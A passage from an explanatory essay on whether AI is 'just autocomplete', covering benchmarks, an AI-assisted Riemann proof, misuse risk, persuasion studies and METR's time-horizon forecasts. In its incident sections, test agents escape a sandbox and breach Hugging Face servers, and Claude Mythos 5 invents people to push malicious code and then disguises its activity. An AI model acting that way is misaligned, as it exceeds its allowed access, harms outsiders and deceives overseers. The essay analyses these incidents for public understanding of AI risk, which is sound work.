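Single discoveries may be lucky or unrepresentative, so researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Four benchmarks are directly relevant to LeCun's list.

| Test | What the system has to do | Early score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Work out a rule from a few examples and apply it | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) |
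| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79% on the standard setup (November 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on a revised set (September 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete paid freelance projects to a professional standard | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) presents puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after an unstated change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. Memorised facts help little. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaced the puzzles with small interactive games, where the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. When the test came out, people could solve every game and frontier models could solve almost none. Eight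 months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same games with the standard setup and 100% when it ran inside software adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The difference came from the setup around the model. A low score can therefore be partly due to the setup, and a high one may depend on engineering that an ordinary user will not have.

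According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the research group Epoch AI declared Tier 4 of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark saturated, meaning that scores on it no longer distinguish strong models. Epoch did so after GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem in the tier that no earlier system had solved.

The Remote Labor Index gives sceptics the most support. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents the briefs for real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in trades such as architecture, product design and video animation, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent managed this for one project in forty. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Anthropic's new model and about 21% for the next best models, including GPT-6 Astra.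 The best available system therefore still fails on nearly six projects in ten, though its success rate is about sixteen times that of the best system thirteen months earlier.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, roughly one number in ln(x) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln(x) for every whole number from 2 to n therefore estimates how many primes there are up to n. For n = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498, an error of 129. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of n, which here is 1,000. Formally, the hypothesis is about the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes the primes. It states that all the points where the function equals zero,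 apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one straight line. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that a proof with AI's help might come in 2050.

Alpöge released a proof, made with Claude, on 20 November 2026. It has about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked it counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no explanatory comments. The proof also covers a family of related functions that govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

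The maintainers of Lean and its library of established mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and not an easier claim with the same name. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the whole proof.

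Alpöge writes that he had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified "toy" version of the problem, and that he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real one. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me". His main example concerns a classic proof of a similar theorem, which depends on how many times over a function equals zero at a point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of advanced constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested using √X links for a sum of length X. The timeline in Alpöge's note begins on 6 October. He admits that he published the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

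Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* concludes that the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, unlike other recent results, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what AI can do alone, while the Riemann proof is evidence that a model can help an expert go well beyond what he knows. Torres also describes a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. A specialist had been reading it for months, but other readers used AI models to find problems in it within about eight hours of its release.

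### Parrots, chess and an "empty triumph"

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) announced the news under an ironic headline that borrowed Bender and Gebru's phrase, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. So many readers took it literally and scolded him for belittling the models that he added a note laughing at those readers. The joke is a fair criticism of the popular use of the phrase to mean that these systems only repeat what they have read. It is a weaker objection to Bender's own thesis about form and meaning, because a Lean proof is pure form, which a program can check without knowing what a prime number is.

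Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that people have misread it. He says that current AI could not have done it alone, since a brilliant mathematician with expertise in AI shaped the work throughout. He also stresses how much the proof owed to Lean and to Mathlib, whose more than two million lines took hundreds of people years to write. Medicine and business have nothing like them. He likens the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, an astonishing feat that carried over to very little else. He also complains that the proof is 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke and that the true length is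 about 60,000 pages.

Marcus is right about the guidance, but needing help from a first-rate number theorist to settle the most famous problem in mathematics is a limitation only by a very high standard. His chess comparison is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and hold the best score on the freelance projects. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster used the same match to describe a turning point, calling OpenAI's solution in September to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

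Marcus's best point is that few fields outside mathematics have anything like Lean, which can immediately check whether a model's step is valid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction, agrees that checking matters. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which he predicts that the same methods will make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He and Marcus disagree about how much that covers. Marcus thinks of biology, business and robotics, where tests are slow or vague, while Yudkowsky thinks of AI research, where a developer can measure whether a new model is better than the old one. The benchmarks fit the view they share. Scores are close to 100% in mathematics, where a program can mark the answers, and the lowest of the four is on freelance work, which people have to judge.

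In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that the proof has little value even if it is correct. They say a proof should be something mathematicians can understand and pass on to each other. On their view, a proof lets readers see for themselves why a theorem is true, and 17 million lines that nobody can follow give certainty but no insight. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that no human being can reasonably claim responsibility for such a document.

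This is a strong objection to celebrating the proof as an advance in human knowledge, at least for now. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to extract the ideas. They have started. On 1 December, hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. But the objection does not support the premise about ability. An argument that is too long for people to follow is still an argument, and a sceptic who says that AI cannot reason needs a case where the reasoning fails.

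The objection does highlight a real weakness, since Claude could not explain what it had found. Alpöge decided not to publish the ordinary-prose version, which he called unreadable "slop". Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than one half must be either greater or less than one half.

### LeCun's narrower claim

LeCun had already changed his position by then. On 12 October 2026 he spoke to journalists in Seoul as chairman of AMI Labs, the company he founded after leaving Meta. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, quotes him as saying that, outside mathematics and software development, current AI only replays the knowledge humanity has built up. He added that systems that depend on learned information do not understand the real world well enough. He thinks robots will need a completely new kind of AI that predicts what to do next,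 as a person does, and can handle actions it never trained for.

In 2024 he made no exception for mathematics or software. Nobody can solve open problems just by repeating what is already known, so by later making that exception he conceded that language models reason in at least those two fields.

His claim is too sweeping outside those fields. The ARC-AGI-3 games are neither mathematics nor programming, and a player has to discover their rules. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes new proteins that OpenAI's general-purpose models designed to attach to chosen targets. About 11% of the designs did so in laboratory tests, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). The general-purpose models did not do this alone, since specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, but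 the proteins could not have been copied from a textbook.

"Replaying" is a fairer description of much everyday use, such as summarising a report or drafting a routine contract. It may also describe many of the successful freelance projects, since human freelancers reuse what they know too. Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence that proved the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects, so models could solve the toughest mathematical problems "but struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast". The freelance scores partly support his view.

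### What AI still does badly

All four benchmarks take place on a computer, so none of them tests the first item on LeCun's list, a model of the physical world. Driverless cars do test it, although they are not chatbots. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports this figure, and that California barred the cars from freeways in November after several had driven into a closed construction zone and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but almost any human driver would have known not to pass the patrol cars. Machines can be safer than people on familiar roads and still misread a scene that is new to them. Household and building work constantly involves new scenes,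 and LeCun's view that it will take a different kind of AI remains reasonable.

AI systems are unevenly reliable even in software, which LeCun counts among their strengths. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's own agents completed, without help, 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that delivers models to users. A person who is good at one of these would probably be passable at the other, but an AI system's success at one task is a poor guide to how it will do at the next. Users often find out where it fails only by trying.

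Long projects make this worse, because small errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never catches its mistakes will complete a hundred steps without an error only 37% of the time. Agents do catch some of their mistakes, and they do best when a test exposes each one, as Lean does. In OpenAI's study, the agents succeeded 46% of the time on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Many paid projects are longer and have no test that exposes each mistake, and on those projects a human supervisor still makes a large difference.

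The premise about ability is therefore false as people usually state it. Language models can reason about problems that are new to them, and agents can plan and carry out work in hundreds of steps. A sceptic can still correctly say that these systems do not learn lasting lessons from experience, that AI is weak at unfamiliar physical work, and that it cannot be trusted to complete a long project unsupervised. These limits are stronger reasons not to rely on AI than to think it harmless, because a system that fails at six projects in ten still succeeds at the other four.

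## Whether a limited system can still do serious harm

The third premise of the autocomplete argument is that a system with such limits cannot do grave harm. A comparison by Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, shows the flaw in this premise. He suggests that saying a language model just predicts the next word is like saying a tiger is "just twitching its next muscle". That is a fair description of how a tiger moves, but a tiger is still dangerous, even though it also cannot do algebra or plan for next month.

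How much harm a system does depends on what it can do, what it has access to, and whether it does what its operators intend. Adler gives the example of the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which threatened some users. Microsoft had not intended this, but the chatbot could not carry out its threats because it could only write in a chat window. It could not send an email, log in to an account or run a program. Developers have since let language models do all three, because agents are of little use otherwise.

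When the operator is a criminal, the danger comes from a system that does exactly as it is told. Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies over copyright, writes in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that the language models anyone can already download are probably powerful enough for determined users to do widespread damage. He thinks this even though he has little patience with science-fiction scenarios and doubts that a rogue AI will design a supervirus.

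Unreliability offers less protection when a system can try many times and needs to succeed only once. A 1% success rate would make an accountant useless, but a burglar who can open one door in a hundred has a 95% chance of getting in somewhere if he can try 300 doors without anyone stopping him (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, if each attempt is independent). Software can make such attempts quickly and cheaply.

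### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. The company reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

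OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage. The models were supposed to solve set exercises inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. They found a way out and searched Hugging Face's systems for material related to the exercises. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained the equivalent of administrator control over one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026), they also reached five customer datasets that seemed related to the test.

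Whether this was serious harm depends on the standard. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public. The incident fell far short of the catastrophes that the best-known warnings describe, but a person who had done the same things could have expected a police investigation.

The damage may also have been small because the agents were looking for answers to a test, and most of what they took could plausibly have helped them pass it. Dubach points out that the agents may have had the access to change the software Hugging Face shipped, even though it contained no unauthorised changes. An operator who wanted to do damage could have given a similar system a more harmful task.

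### The British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar experience later that month. It ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using agents running on seven different models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and the other two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

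In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real, publicly used software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI also reported that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being careful.

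This behaviour was more likely because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Customers cannot buy the models in that form. AISI was also unsure when, or whether, the agents had understood that their targets were real. An agent that believes it is in an exercise may not intend to harm anyone.

Even if the agent believed it was in an exercise, the maintainer was a real person, and a system that makes that mistake can do real damage. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, and its report describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. AISI also cautions that the report covers a small number of events under very specific conditions, so it does not show how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

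### LeCun's explanation

Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about these incidents and blames the people who built the tests. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He added that the sandboxes "were leaky and horribly designed" and that many AI companies do not understand cybersecurity.

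Much of the evidence supports his view. OpenAI describes its agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the exercises. At AISI, a mistake in the instructions led some agents to believe, wrongly, that they had to go beyond the challenge to solve it, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. Anthropic found four incidents of its own, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts for more cases and found none as bad.

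The explanation fits the British test less well. AISI had opened the connection itself, so no agent there broke out of its sandbox. Bad test design made the behaviour more likely, but it cannot be the whole cause, because some agents attacked outsiders even in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

"What they've been asked to do" can also include things nobody wanted. A private detective asked to find a document might burgle a house to get it, which fulfils the request in a way the client never intended. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026), after the spirits in stories who grant wishes to the letter. Geoffrey Hinton describes the machines in much the same way as LeCun but draws the opposite conclusion. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains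 how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them" and that human well-being is not. If a system treats its task as the only thing that matters, its operators have to anticipate and rule out every unacceptable way of completing it.

LeCun's explanation also creates a problem for the autocomplete argument, because blaming the sandbox means accepting that the system needed one. A flaw in a sandbox matters only if the system inside can find it. OpenAI's agents got out through flaws that the software's maker did not know about, whereas a phone keyboard's word suggestions would not have escaped even a very poor sandbox.

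LeCun made a narrower claim in Seoul. 박 quotes him as saying that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. That is very probably true, but a system can do a lot of damage without controlling humanity, as computer viruses have for decades.

### What "preventable" implies

LeCun also calls the incidents "totally preventable". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, takes a similar view and told CNBC that the Hugging Face intrusion was the "responsibility of the OpenAI management". Bessent refused to let AI companies shift their liability to the government and said they could slow down whenever they liked (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*).

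Neither man's remark supports the third premise, since a preventable harm is one that can happen. Bessent does not seem to think AI is harmless. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also said the United States would propose a system for warning of AI incidents jointly with China.

The harder question is who should do the preventing. OpenAI's own chronology shows several missed chances:

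- Around 26 May, a team inside the company noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents probing the internal network. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop.
- On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Investigators found the next day that agents had taken administrator control of it.
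- On 7 July, after some repairs, the company resumed the tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
- On 19 July OpenAI noticed suspicious activity again, three days after Hugging Face had told the world about the break-in.

People and tools at OpenAI detected much of this as it happened, but nobody both understood what it meant and had the authority to stop the tests. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another, and that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. This is an argument for giving that job to particular people. LeCun said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. His comparison also supports having dedicated safety staff, since jets are safe because many engineers and inspectors work on little else.

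A sceptic could reasonably reply that OpenAI, like any large company, needed competent network security and had no use for philosophers of machine intelligence. This is partly right, since better isolation would have stopped the agents whatever their aims. But the staff who handled the June alarm treated it as an ordinary security matter and let the test run. Ordinary security assumes an outside attacker, whereas here the company's own product was trying to get out while doing a task the company had set. Foreseeing that takes some knowledge of how models behave under such tasks.

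The other reply, more uncomfortable for those who give the warnings, is that OpenAI employed safety researchers and AISI exists to study AI risk, yet both let agents attack outsiders in tests meant to make AI safer. A safety team evidently does not guarantee safety, and its experiments can themselves be dangerous. That is a reason to demand better safety work, with closer monitoring and tighter limits on what a test can reach, which both organisations have since promised. It would justify abandoning safety work only if the models were harmless outside tests. That remains possible, since AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour there, but without the tests there would be much less evidence either way.

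Crude safeguards can also hinder the people they ought to protect. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with the leading commercial models, their filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. The company had to run an openly available Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safety measures.

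### Harm by words alone

A system that can only converse can still affect the person it talks to, and language models are very good at this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a human or AI persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

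| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI that had beaten the debaters also coached them. They could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

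The AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster, which is roughly what one might expect of a very good text generator. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A sceptic who calls the AI a text generator still has to account for how well it persuades people. In a further experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to the charity Save the Children, a skill that a fraudster would also find useful.

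Large-scale fraud used to need many people to hold the conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI could remove that obstacle. They tested single conversations, typically about 14 minutes long, in which the AI set out to persuade. Slow, hidden persuasion appears to be weaker, as it hardly changed what people thought in a study by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

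### Biology and the sceptic's best evidence

Many warnings about misuse concern biological weapons, and here a well-designed experiment supports the sceptic. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with no laboratory experience to work with or without help from AI models on a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. The help made no significant difference to whether participants completed the tasks.

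This is better evidence than a high score on a written biology test, because making a weapon requires handling living material successfully, and written advice is a poor substitute for practice with the equipment. It is the best example there is of a real limit on ability preventing harm. However, a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and its participants were beginners, so it does not show how much a trained biologist would gain. The models also date from the middle of 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

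The other important evidence concerns loss of control. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the dangers of the models it had on 15 July, the strongest of which were Mythos 5 and an unreleased system it calls Model 2. It judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their makers did not intend) to be low. The evaluation group METR reviewed that judgement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and agreed with it as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its training of the models to behave well.

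This finding is valuable to a sceptic because it comes from specialists who take the danger seriously, and it rests on the same ground as the third premise, that the systems are too limited to cause a catastrophe. The review was fairly light. It was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it removed nothing. METR had much fuller access for a later study of a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. That study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also found that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but that they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

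METR's reason matters as much as its verdict. A model might pose little risk because it cannot do serious damage, because it would not do so even if it could, or because its makers would catch it in time. If a model is safe because it reliably behaves well, a stronger model trained in the same way might be safe too. But if it is safe only because it is weak, that reassurance no longer holds once models can do serious damage.

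METR had reason not to rely on good behaviour. Ten days after the date Anthropic's report covers, Mythos 5 began its attempts on the software project in AISI's test, and a careful maintainer stopped it. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

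So the third premise is probably true of the models METR examined if it refers to catastrophe, but it was false by July 2026 if it refers to more ordinary serious harm, such as breaking into a company's servers. Even the claim about catastrophe will not stay true for long if abilities keep growing, as many researchers expect. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the company's models at "very low, but not fully negligible", and by August 2026 the company described it as "low".

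A sceptic could reasonably rely on the models' weakness for now and reconsider when it ends, provided there is a way to tell when that happens. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control, and that it is hard to set a confident limit on that risk even a few months ahead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale", and METR was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk if there were one.

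## Why some researchers expect rapid gains in ability

The fourth premise of the autocomplete argument is that AI much more capable than today's is not near. METR judged the models of July 2026 unlikely to cause a catastrophe mainly because they were too weak, so it matters a good deal whether this premise is true. Researchers can't test a claim about the future directly, but they can measure how fast AI has been improving and ask whether the causes of that improvement will last.

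### How METR measures a time horizon

Models reach near-maximum scores on one benchmark after another, so no single test can track progress for long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed a longer-lasting measure called the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as a two-hour task. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally,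 METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, H is its time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is exactly 50%. If H is two hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

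A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

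### How fast the horizon has grown

If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

A one-hour horizon that doubles every seven months reaches 16 hours after 28 months, or four doublings. If it doubles every four months, it doubles seven times in that period and reaches 128 hours. A three-month disagreement about the doubling time therefore leads to an eightfold difference in the forecast.

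In March 2025, METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated it with more tasks and found faster growth in recent years.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of one hour on METR's revised tasks. A year later, the horizon would be 3.3 hours if it doubled every seven months, or 8 hours if it doubled every four. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate is very imprecise, but even its lower end is above the 3.3 hours expected from the slower trend.

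The imprecision comes from a shortage of long tasks. METR had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and had timed people on just five of them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months.

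Outside analysts have found the growth rate more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could more than double or halve a model's horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models made the easier gain in 2023 and 2024, so the chart overstates their progress in those years. This problem affects the growth since then less, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily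 with length.

### Falling costs

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about four hundredths of a cent.

The cost in that example fell far faster than average. Estimates vary widely with the test, though all of them show costs falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another.

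As costs fall, abilities found only in the most expensive systems soon become common, though the lower cost does not itself improve the best model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best models able to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Lower costs also let a developer run many more copies of a model for the same money. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in Anthropic's computing spending at fourfold a year. A company that spent four times as much at a thirteenth of the price could buy 52 times as many answers of the same quality. Only part of Anthropic's spending goes on running models, but some of that part now goes on research into better ones.

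### AI that does AI research

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on this. In its November study, it estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. Spending shows how much researchers rely on the agents but doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

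OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The label "intern" is generous, since the system fails at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks when it works alone. OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, and someone had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

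The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation with access to internal data and staff. The score METR used, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the extra speed was due to AI. On these figures, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

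These numbers are less certain than they look. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmark questions were, the increase ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The 80% is explicitly a guess. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at publicly released models could still argue that there had been one jump and no general acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR also disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic said could help competitors, so outsiders have to take a large part of the case on trust.

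### The feedback argument and where it could stall

If better AI models speed up AI research, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months.

How fast AI improves depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. Ten generations then take about four and a half years, instead of ten years at a steady pace. But good ideas also get harder to find. If this slows development more than AI's help speeds it up, and each generation takes 20% longer than the last, ten generations take 26 years.

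Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three links: more capable models must supply more research labour, more labour must increase total research effort, and more effort must produce more capable models. He thinks recent events show that the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The second is the most likely to fail, because researchers also need experiments, which require computing power and do not run faster when researchers think faster.

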